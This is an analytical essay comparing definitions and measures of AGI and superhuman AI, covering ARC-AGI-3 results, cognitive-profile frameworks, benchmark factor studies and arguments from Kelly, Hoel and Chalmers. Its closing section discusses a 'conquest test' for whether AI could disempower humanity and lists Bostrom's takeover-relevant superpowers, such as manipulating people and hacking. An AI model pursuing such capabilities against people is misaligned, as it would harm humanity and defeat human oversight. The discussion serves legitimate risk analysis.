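Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the software around the model. Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserves its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2's perfect score came from the same set-up. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, Astra scored 62.7% at best and 17.5% at a low reasoning setting. The set-up that preserves reasoning looks like the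 fairer comparison with humans, because people keep their thoughts between moves. However, the standard set-up treats all companies' models alike, and ARC Prize believes that a real AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too.

"Efficient" is ambiguous too. Astra needed fewer actions than people, but its 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought about 1,470 human attempts.

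By this family's measure, the best models are superhuman at learning ARC-AGI-3 games if performance is measured in actions and compared with that of the median member of the public. ARC Prize defines AGI much more broadly, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It declined to call Astra AGI because the games are small, closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

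### Matching the profile of a human mind

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It divides this into ten abilities, from general knowledge and mathematics to hearing and speed, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which came out of a century of psychologists' work on the parts of human ability. The paper adapts human tests for each ability and weights the ten equally. A score of 100% means AGI.

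GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 points out of 10 for general knowledge, and 7 for reasoning about new problems. It scored zero for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling the gist of a story after a delay and applying a user's corrections in later sessions without a reminder. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the AI of the time was narrower than a well-educated person but far smarter at some specific tasks.

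These scores are old, and the models change every month. In August 2026, the newest result on the web page for *A Definition of AGI* was still GPT-5's 57%, so the published scores don't show whether Astra or Claude Fable meets the paper's definition. Anyone running a new test would also have to decide what counts as memory. Frieder's agents record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files that persist after the model's working context fills up. An examiner might or might not accept these files, which work like a notebook, as memory.

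*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at DeepMind (2026), would count a tool's help if the tool came built into the system. The paper favours testing the whole system with its tools, though it grants that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. It proposes a different list of ten faculties, including attention, self-monitoring and social understanding, and measures speed separately because speed depends partly on hardware. For each faculty, the system gets a percentile showing what share of a human sample it outperforms. The paper illustrates the method with imaginary systems, so it doesn't yet show whether superhuman AI exists either.

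The two schemes differ in how well they can measure superhuman ability. The Hendrycks score stops at 100%, so GPT-5 would get the same full marks in mathematics if it were the best mathematician in history. Burnell's percentiles can measure somewhat higher ability, but a system that outperforms everyone in the sample may still do worse than someone outside it.

### Levels of performance

Morris's grid has several levels of performance rather than a single pass mark. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists its thresholds for general systems. A "competent" system matches half of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Most people have used "AGI" to mean the competent level.

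Morris uses "skilled adults" to mean people who have the skill in question, which makes the test much harder than Burnell's. A model could translate Finnish better than half of a representative sample of adults and still be worse than most translators, because few people in the sample would know any Finnish.

Morris's team placed the language models of 2023 at "emerging", the lowest level above no AI. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that the team's 2025 update left them there. Early in 2026 Todd agreed, because the best models were still worse than almost all humans at some things, such as projects lasting more than a couple of days, dealing with people trying to cheat them, and learning from experience over more than about a week. He added that they couldn't beat children at Pokémon. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had completed Pokémon FireRed, so lists like this need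 checking every few months.

Genewein and colleagues use "competent" as their standard for AGI, and their judgement that current models are not general enough is DeepMind's most recent. Readers can't check that judgement against a number, because the grid has only two columns, "narrow" and "general", and doesn't specify how many tasks make a system general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees of generality instead, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. With five degrees, two people could agree that Astra is far more general than AlphaFold even if they disagree about whether Astra is general.

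### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to do better than people at most paid work. Google's definition, as Fletcher and Khan point out, requires only that AI be "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". A model that only equalled people at both would meet Google's definition but not OpenAI's.

Fletcher and Khan describe a test of economic ability suggested by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann would say that "transformative AI" had arrived once agents could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

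Todd similarly says that the charter's definition is met only if employers would prefer an AI to a human for almost any job. In early 2026, he thought they clearly would not. It is harder to say whether they would prefer Astra. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, according to an EconoTimes article of October 2026. Even a very high score would leave out much of what makes an employee worth hiring, such as the ability to notice that the task itself is a mistake.

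The definition also ties intelligence to prices. A machine can replace a worker even if it does the job less well, because it is cheap and can run around the clock. People also do plenty of demanding mental work unpaid.

### Inner understanding

The philosopher John Searle denied that any of these tests could settle the matter. In 1980 he imagined himself in a closed room, where people outside pass him questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He follows a rule book in English that tells him which characters to write in reply, based only on the shapes of the ones he receives. The people outside take him for a fluent speaker, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, because it too only follows rules about symbols, and he concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

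Many critics reply that Searle is only one component, and that the room as a whole, with its rules and records, understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rule book, work outdoors and still not understand a word of Chinese. His critics respond that a person who had memorised such a book might contain a second system that understands Chinese even though he doesn't.

On Searle's view, the models of late 2026 have no understanding, and no later model that owes its abilities to its program alone will have any, even with a perfect test score. He thought some machines could think, since he regarded the brain as a kind of machine, but he held that an artificial one would need physical powers like the brain's. Goldfeder and colleagues say that one could add a third axis to their map, running from observable capability to subjective understanding. They leave it out because it offers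 "no falsifiable test for engineering progress". That is a fair reason for engineers to ignore the question, but it doesn't show that Searle was wrong.

### One claim, several verdicts

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of definitions to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under what he calls the performance family, which requires a system just to match or beat people at a range of tasks, and then only if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. The *Nature* comment's argument is close to this family.

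The claim failed under the Hendrycks definition because GPT-5 lacked memory, and under Morris's levels because the models were only "emerging". It failed under Chollet's definition because the best entry in the 2025 competition had solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2. Aguilera Briones left the verdict under the economic definition open because he lacked evidence that AI was replacing workers on a large scale. A last group, which holds that AGI has no single proper definition, declined to give a verdict. Aguilera Briones didn't include Searle's view.

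His most useful observation is about the phrase "well-educated adult". The phrase makes the claim's standard sound demanding, but the claim is based only on tasks at which machines win. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same phrase but require machines to match such an adult across the whole profile of abilities. People who hear the claim may well assume it meets this harder standard.

He also rated each definition for how well it would settle public disputes, as high, partial or low. The performance family did worst. It doesn't list the tasks in advance or specify which humans a machine must beat, so someone who wants to announce AGI can choose both afterwards. He sees some merit in the reply that the stricter families set the wrong standard, and that a system which does most of an educated person's job needn't also solve odd puzzles. But he treats this as an argument about which definition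 to adopt, and thinks people should make it openly.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, grouped them and did all the scoring himself, and he says independent raters would have to repeat the exercise. Some of his evidence, which dates from 2024 and 2025, is now out of date, though his finding that verdicts differ by definition has held up better than the individual verdicts. Faisal reports that the winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. This removes Aguilera Briones's main ground for the verdict under Chollet's definition. ARC Prize still declines to call any model AGI, but for a different reason.

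### How wording moves a forecast

Definitions also affect predictions. In a 2023 survey, AI experts gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which the survey described in terms of occupations, was 2116, as Aguilera Briones reports.

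An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast dates for the two should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Perhaps people who read "every task" think of the kind of thing computers already do, while people who read "every occupation" think of nurses and judges. Whatever the reason, much of the apparent opinion about technology was a response to how the question was phrased.

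The experts gave these dates before GPT-5 and Astra, and might answer very differently today. But the gap between the dates is still a reason to check exactly which event any newer forecast predicts.

### Have people moved the standards?

Critics often complain that people change the definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives examples. People treated chess as a test of thinking until Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and then gave it much less weight. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, hardly anyone noticed. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss an ability as a mechanical trick once a machine has it, to reserve real intelligence for themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost", and they wrote their definition partly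 to give the term a fixed meaning.

That hasn't ended the accusations. Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived but didn't define it, and Gary Marcus replied that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* then said that Marcus had helped write the Hendrycks definition but had since switched to ten requirements from a bet he had made, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. If that is right, Marcus has raised his standard for AGI.

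The usual reply is that the old tests were poor. People chose chess because they assumed that anything able to beat a grandmaster would also be intelligent in other ways. Deep Blue showed that this assumption was false, since it could only play chess, so it was reasonable to drop the test. This reply works less well for the Turing test. A machine that can hold a convincing conversation about anything has the breadth that Deep Blue lacked, and people who had long treated the test as decisive should explain what they now think it missed.

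ARC Prize has a better defence than most because it declared its position in advance. While ARC-AGI-3 was still unsolved, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on it, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving it "doesn't mean we have AGI", but that failure to solve it would mean we don't. He was describing a necessary condition, so it is fair to ask for more once a machine has met it. The foundation also admitted that it had been wrong to predict that AI would keep needing more actions than people, since Astra needed fewer.

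Next, it is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. These are more open to criticism because most people have never invented anything important. A machine that fails a test most people would also fail could still be at the ordinary human level. Its failure could show only that it isn't superhuman in that respect.

Aguilera Briones suggests that a fair standard is fixed before anyone sees the results, and that any revision should apply only to later systems and leave the old results interpretable. When someone proposes a new requirement for AGI, readers can ask when it was first proposed and whether ordinary people satisfy it. A requirement is suspect if it appeared just after a machine met the previous one and most people would fail it.

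### The verdicts in late 2026

The same few models receive all of these verdicts.

| Definition | What counts | Has AI reached the human level? | What would be superhuman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance family | Beating people at a range of tasks | Yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks | A clear win on the same tasks |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Nobody can compute it; Genewein and colleagues judge that models are not yet general enough | Any score above that of humans, for a chosen reference machine |
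| Chollet | Efficiency in learning new skills | On ARC-AGI-3, yes, in the more generous set-up; ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI | Learning any human skill with less experience than people need |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human mental abilities | No for GPT-5, at 57%; no newer score on the official page in August 2026 | The scale stops at the human level |
| Morris | Percentile among skilled adults, across most tasks | "Emerging" in 2025; not general enough according to Genewein and colleagues | Outperforming everyone across most tasks |
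| OpenAI | Economically valuable work | No in early 2026, according to Todd; untested for Astra on GDPval | The definition already requires it |
| Searle | Understanding, whatever the performance | No, and no test score could change this | No score would count |

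## How to compare minds that are better at some things and worse at others

Several of the definitions in the last section assume that we can add up a system's strengths and weaknesses and compare the total with a person's. The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejected this assumption in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog The Technium. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept".

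Kelly criticized a diagram in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that shows intelligence as a single line from small animals to geniuses and beyond. He compared it to the old idea of a ladder of evolution. Every living species comes from an equally long line of successful reproduction, so bacteria are as highly evolved as people. If there were a ladder of intelligence, he wrote, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, but we have no evidence of such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly expected future machines to be "extra-human", meaning outside our experience but not necessarily above us.

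Kelly also forecast that "no one entity will do all we do better". He based this on the engineering rule that nobody can optimise everything at once, so a mind that does a bit of everything will lose to specialists. Machines taken together can outdo the human body at running, lifting and cutting, but after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. The forecast is hard to reconcile with his claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because the phrase would describe a machine that did everything better than we do. So even if Kelly is right that some comparisons have no answer, he may be wrong to say this of all of them.

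### Uneven profiles and dominance

Suppose there are three tests of thinking, each marked out of 100, and people score 60 on each. The last three columns show three ways of turning the marks into one number.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Equal weights | Test 3 counts for 80% | Weakest score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 73 | 70 |
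| System B | 99 | 99 | 40 | 79.3 | 51.8 | 40 |

System A's lowest mark is 70, so its average is at least 70 under any weighting, while people average 60 under every weighting. System A therefore dominates people, meaning that it is at least as good on every task compared and better on some. System B has an uneven profile, which people in AI often call "jagged". It scores well above people when the tests count equally, but below them when the third test's weight passes about 66%.

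Kelly's objection is therefore right about B and wrong about A. The computer scientist Edward Felten used baseball to make this reply in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power, but every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than Felten because they beat him at each one. He added that superintelligence could exist even if everything else in Kelly's essay were true, since a machine doesn't have to be like us or without limits to outperform us.

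Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any total score for a profile like B's is arbitrary. One could list all the types of task, weight them and calculate a score, but for every such "Model X" there will be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. This is true of very uneven profiles, but people who disagree about weights can still agree about which mind scores higher. If everyone accepts that no single test should count for more than half, B averages at least 69.5 and scores higher than people whichever weights they choose within that limit.

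The result also depends on the scale of the marks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, argues that a small gain in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Suppose an examiner decides that marks above 60 are easy to gain and marks below 60 are serious failures, and re-marks all three tests so that 40 becomes 10, 60 stays the same and 99 becomes 70. System B now averages 50 on equal weights and loses, though its answers have not changed. System A still wins, because any sensible re-marking keeps a better performance above a worse one.

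Dominance avoids these choices but is very strict, and it still depends on the list of tests. If someone adds a fourth test on which System A does worse than people, A no longer dominates them. A commenter on Felten's essay pointed out that his analogy leaves out this difficulty, since we know what skills a centre fielder needs but know much less about what makes up intelligence. With thousands of tasks on the list, a machine would lose dominance through one odd failure, which is a good reason for Bostrom's definition to require only "virtually all" domains.

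### The no-free-lunch argument

If Kelly's forecast is right, no machine will ever dominate people, and every comparison will be like the one with System B. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel tried to give the forecast a firmer basis in a July 2017 essay, which he later updated in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. He cited the no-free-lunch theorems, which Hassabis also used against LeCun.

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, Wolpert and Macready considered programs that search a set of options for the best one. Each problem is defined by a "cost function", which gives every option a value. They proved that all these programs do equally well "when averaged over all possible cost functions". Loosely speaking, if one program beats another on some problems, it must lose to it on just as many others.

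For example, if each of three boxes may or may not contain a coin, there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher who can open two boxes finds at least one coin in six of the eight, whichever two she opens and even if she looks in one before choosing the next, so no strategy is better than any other.

Now suppose that the third box is always empty, which leaves four possible arrangements. A searcher who opens the first two boxes finds a coin in three of the four arrangements, but one who opens the last two boxes finds a coin in only two of the four. When the problems have a pattern, a searcher who uses it does better than one who ignores it.

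If every problem in a finite set counts equally, all search methods tie if and only if the set is "closed under permutation" (Igel and Toussaint, 2004, *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*). A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the values among the options of any problem in it always produces another problem in the set. The four arrangements don't meet this condition, because swapping the contents of the first and third boxes can put a coin in the box that is always empty.

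The problems in our world almost certainly don't meet it either. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph nearly always produces noise that no camera would record, and shuffling the heights on a map produces a landscape that exists nowhere. A mind that expects neighbouring points to resemble each other has an advantage on real photographs and maps, without doing worse on any other problem it will meet. Wolpert and Macready drew a similar lesson in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, where they wrote that the theorems highlight the need to exploit problem-specific knowledge to do better than random.

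The theorems also apply to humans. Averaged over all possible problems, a human does no better than blind guessing. But as one of Hoel's readers replied, humans are still better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, so the theorems don't rule out one mind being better than another at many problems.

Hoel grants that the theorems cover every possible problem, regardless of how likely each one is to arise. He bases his argument on a looser "No Free Lunch principle", which he thinks holds across evolution, learning and engineering. He asks us to imagine a "superorganism" that is fitter than every existing creature in that creature's own environment. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature but nobody could build it, and he thinks the same is true of a superintelligence.

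The analogy sets the standard too high. The superorganism has to beat the best specialist in every environment, whereas a superhuman machine only has to beat humans, who are generalists. Hoel's examples have the same fault. He says no single network plays perfect Go, factors immense numbers quickly, tells a funny story, bluffs at poker and plans world domination, but people don't play perfect Go either. In his update he conceded that single systems now do well at many tasks, and said he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

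Many of the trade-offs in human brains come from biology. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a 2017 reply to Kelly and Hoel, lists several. A larger head would have trouble getting through the birth canal, and a larger brain would use more energy and produce more heat. Our cortical neurons are already near the size below which they would start to fire at random. Evolution also selected brains for reproducing in a social group, which isn't the same as solving problems. A computer has different limits, and it might be able to switch between ways of thinking that interfere with each other in a person.

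Kelly asks what evidence we have that humans aren't already at the maximum possible intelligence. These biological limits, such as the birth canal's limit on head size, are some evidence, because it would be a strange coincidence if the best possible mind fell within them. They don't show how far above us the maximum is.

### Abilities that go together

The reply to Kelly so far covers only cases of dominance, which may be rare. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the everyday use of "intelligence" more broadly by comparing it to "strength". Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling, gripping and so on. We use one word for these abilities because they usually go together. It may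 be impossible to say whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since Tyson might win at boxing and Schwarzenegger at lifting. Likewise, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but it may be impossible to say whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

Alexander gives correlations to show how closely the abilities are related. A correlation is 1 when two scores rise in perfect step and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation is 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands, and 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, the American college entrance test. He says that if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights, we ought to give up the word "strength". By his argument, whether "intelligence" is a useful word depends on evidence, and evidence about people may not apply to machines.

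Chalmers, whose elimination test appeared earlier, had already applied something like that test to Good's argument about machines that design better machines. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first states the argument in terms of intelligence, then restates it for readers who doubt that there is any such thing. He replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H, and makes three assumptions:

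1. G amplifies itself. An increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
2. We can create systems with more G than we have.
3. H is something we care about, and a large enough increase in G will always produce some increase in H.

G might be programming ability, and H some kind of reasoning. If the first system we build has 1.1 times our G, it can build a second with at least 1.1 times its own G, and so on. After n generations, G is at least 1.1ⁿ times ours, which is more than 100 times ours by the 49th generation. H rises with G, unless something such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop interrupts the process.

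This version of the argument doesn't use the word "smarter", so Kelly's complaint about that word no longer applies, but the assumptions may still be false. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious threat to the first. If the gains were 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, G would never get more than about 21% above its starting point. The third assumption requires abilities to rise together, and Chalmers calls the extent to which they do "a substantive open question". He finds it more plausible that a self-amplifying capacity would bring scientific ability than that it would bring happiness. But he notes that G need not produce H directly. For example, a superb programmer with no gift for chemistry might write a program that is good at chemistry.

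### Do the abilities of AI models rise together?

Researchers have tested this by treating AI models like people sitting a set of exams. They look for the single combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, which they call the first factor or first component, depending on which of two similar methods they use. If scores on all the tests were perfectly correlated, this combination would account for 100% of the variation.

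The psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong first factor in 2024, and later work has repeated the result with newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one across ten popular benchmarks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found one, as did *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The newest study, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), used a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Zhu counted each combination of model and reasoning setting separately and calls it a configuration.

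| Study | What it compared | Differences due to the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, on tests from 2023 or later | About 50% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 tests | 79% |
| Human test-takers, as Krakauer reports | Many sets of tests | 40–60% |

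The studies used different tests and methods, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but chance can't explain them. In random data of the same size as Zhu's, the first factor would rarely account for more than 15%. The pattern also holds across different kinds of tests. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. By Alexander's standard, then, it is useful to call one AI model "more capable" than another.

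Some of the agreement arises because newer models are better at everything, so a model from 2025 will outrank one from 2019 on almost any test. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu did something similar, using a narrower measure that counts only the differences the tests share, and the share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu's estimate uses only 96 configurations and is so uncertain that the data are compatible with no fall at all. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead. Zhu reports that this adjustment lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. A common factor remains after all three adjustments, though it is weaker than the raw figures suggest.

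The number of other factors depends partly on the rule a statistician uses to count them. Zhu found just one, using a rule fixed in advance. Maimon and colleagues, in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), used a more permissive rule and found eight among 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu also tried to predict models' scores on tests of paid professional work from their scores on the other tests. A single number, the plain average of the other scores, accounted for 77% of the differences between models, and a description with three factors accounted for 81%.

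Krakauer argues that the common factor no longer explains differences in models' scores as well as it did. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the differences among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when models trained to reason at length arrived. He acknowledges that the last group contained four models, far too few to support the conclusion.

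#### One ability or one business plan?

Benchmark scores can share a strong common factor for different reasons. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which the scores would look much the same. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all.

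Models scored high on Epoch AI's second component if they were good at long computer tasks and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and that did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Those models are old now, and in either world a company that worked on mathematics could expect its models to get better at it.

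In the deep world, a machine's weak points should shrink as it improves at other things, but in the contingent world they shrink only when somebody pays to fix them, so weaknesses that no customer cares about could last for years. The contingent world also makes Chalmers's third assumption less likely in its simple form, because getting better at programming wouldn't directly improve a machine's reasoning about other subjects. It weakens his fallback less, since a machine that programs better could still do the separate work that each ability needs.

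#### The missing comparison with people

All these studies compare machines with other machines. Suppose three successive models score 50, 80 and 99 on one test and 10, 25 and 40 on another. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.99, and the third model is clearly the most capable of the three. But if people score 60 on both tests, the third model is better than people on the first test and worse on the second, which is the same profile as System B's, even though a single common factor would explain nearly all the differences between the models.

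The choice of tests makes comparison harder. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* reports a strong common factor, interprets it as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, and proposes tests of more basic abilities. Exams in reading, mathematics and coding can't show whether those who do well on them are also good at judging a stranger's mood. Epoch AI warns that its single capability index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very good in its own field.

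### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep a profile like B's. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange", meaning that AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. They accept a definition close to Legg and Hutter's, but argue that reducing intelligence to one number always requires arbitrary choices. They would drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

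Their best argument is that a single result may prove little about general intelligence. Image-recognition programs make absurd mistakes when researchers change pictures in ways too small for people to see. Critics concluded that the programs had never learned what the objects were. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a creature that didn't, and nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence. If Walsh's eight-year-old finds something trivial that Astra can't do, the child may have found only a blind spot. Successes call for the same caution. In people, a high IQ score may go with other abilities, but a machine with the same score may have none of them.

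They are less convincing when they rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that people's intellectual skills correlate poorly. Alexander's SAT figure is evidence against that view, and even Krakauer, who doesn't think the common factor in people shows a single cause, describes the correlations as overwhelmingly positive. They also give little support for their forecast that people will keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from AI's. A difference in design makes an uneven profile likely, but it doesn't guarantee that AI will be worse than people at something. System A is uneven too. And a particular weakness may not last long, as the quick rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

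### Choosing weights for a purpose

The reply about "organic lunches" suggests a way to compare uneven minds without agreeing on what intelligence is. It counts only the skills that help an agent predict and influence the actual world more powerfully than humans can together. The agent can do the same things with these skills whether we call them higher intelligence or just a different style of thinking. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue similarly in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer "No" to the title question, but argue that a machine with its own limits and complications could still surpass us by as much as we surpass chimpanzees.

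The choice of weights is less arbitrary when the comparison has a purpose. In a contest for control of the modern world, System B's low score on the third test should count for almost nothing if the test measures stone-throwing, but it might count for a great deal if the test measures persuading people or getting hold of materials. A purpose also helps to decide whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. An investor's good years can make up for bad ones, so it makes sense to average them. A pilot who navigates brilliantly but can't land is no use, so pilots should be judged by their weakest score.

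The 2017 reply says that we don't know very well which skills give an agent power over the world, and that human-style thinking is probably not the best set of skills for gaining it. So nobody can yet choose the right weights for those skills and use benchmark scores to compare minds by that power. But a choice of weights can now be wrong, because an agent that tried to gain power would succeed or fail regardless of the weights people had chosen.

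## Testing for the ability to conquer

The conquest test is whether an AI could defeat or disempower humanity if it tried. On this view, an AI that could do so is superhuman in the sense that matters. People who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on the result, because their beliefs about whether machines can think would not affect whether an AI could defeat them. One bill in the US Congress uses disempowerment as a legal criterion.

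People still have to agree on what counts as defeat. Holden Karnofsky, who moved from charity research to the risks of AI, defines it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, as meaning that "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He excludes subtler harms such as manipulation. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who estimate the chance of "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Extinction is harder to bring about than defeat, since a conqueror can leave most people alive.

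### The forest fire and the chimpanzees

In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand its chemistry. Likewise, they argue, if machines covered the Earth with their own infrastructure and gave off enough waste heat to boil the oceans, everyone would die whether or not anybody had defined "intelligence". The lack of a definition wouldn't stop people from building such machines, since people made fire long before they understood combustion.

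Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the word "intelligence" refers to something real. Over thirty years, humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains has given us, rather than chimpanzees, control over the fate of the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "intelligence" without claiming to understand it well, and they apply the word to what a mind can do, not to the processes inside it. They concede that a machine doing world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists might not be "truly intelligent" on some definitions, but it would still have enormous effects.

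The fire example shows that something can be dangerous before anyone has defined it, but not that danger is a sign of intelligence, since fire kills people without being intelligent. The argument that intelligence leads to power therefore depends on the comparison with chimpanzees, and critics have disputed that part of the comparison.

Bostrom had used a similar comparison in *Superintelligence*, where he argued that a fairly small improvement in the brain gave humans a spectacular gain in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that much larger increases in brain size and complexity earlier in evolution brought no such gain. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book, quotes Davis asking whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

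The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that machines could have advantages much larger than any elephant has over a mouse. Bostrom thinks physics would allow a mind to run at least a million times faster than a brain, though this estimate doesn't describe any existing machine. At that speed, a group of AI scientists could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis had objected that "all that running faster does is to save you time", but saving time is a large advantage in a contest.

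Another explanation of human power is culture. One member of the reading group asked why we should credit general intelligence when a better ability to store and pass on information would also explain our success. Another said that people 20,000 years ago were closer to chimpanzees in what they could do than to people with the internet. A third replied that those people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never managed. Both points seem right, because our brains let us accumulate knowledge, and that knowledge then gave us much of our power. But this makes the comparison with chimpanzees less useful for forecasting what machines will do, because a machine can read what humans have written and so could inherit much of our culture without having a better brain than ours.

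### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom's book is more specific about what a machine would need. He lists six "cognitive superpowers":

- improving its own intelligence
- planning for distant goals in the face of opposition
- manipulating people
- hacking
- developing technology
- making money

A machine doesn't need to start with all six. One that was very good at AI research, for example, might use that ability to give itself social skills.

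*Superintelligence 8* explains that Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. This is a stricter standard than Good's, which required an ultraintelligent machine to surpass any one person. A machine with Bostrom's hacking superpower would have to outdo all the world's security experts and their computers combined. It could lose that superpower without changing, if its rivals caught up.

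Bostrom preferred such a list to a score because he doubted that we could learn anything useful from a score. If we learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, he wrote in a passage that MIRI quotes, "we would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do." It might be a set of special-purpose programs that solved intelligence-test puzzles and could do little else.

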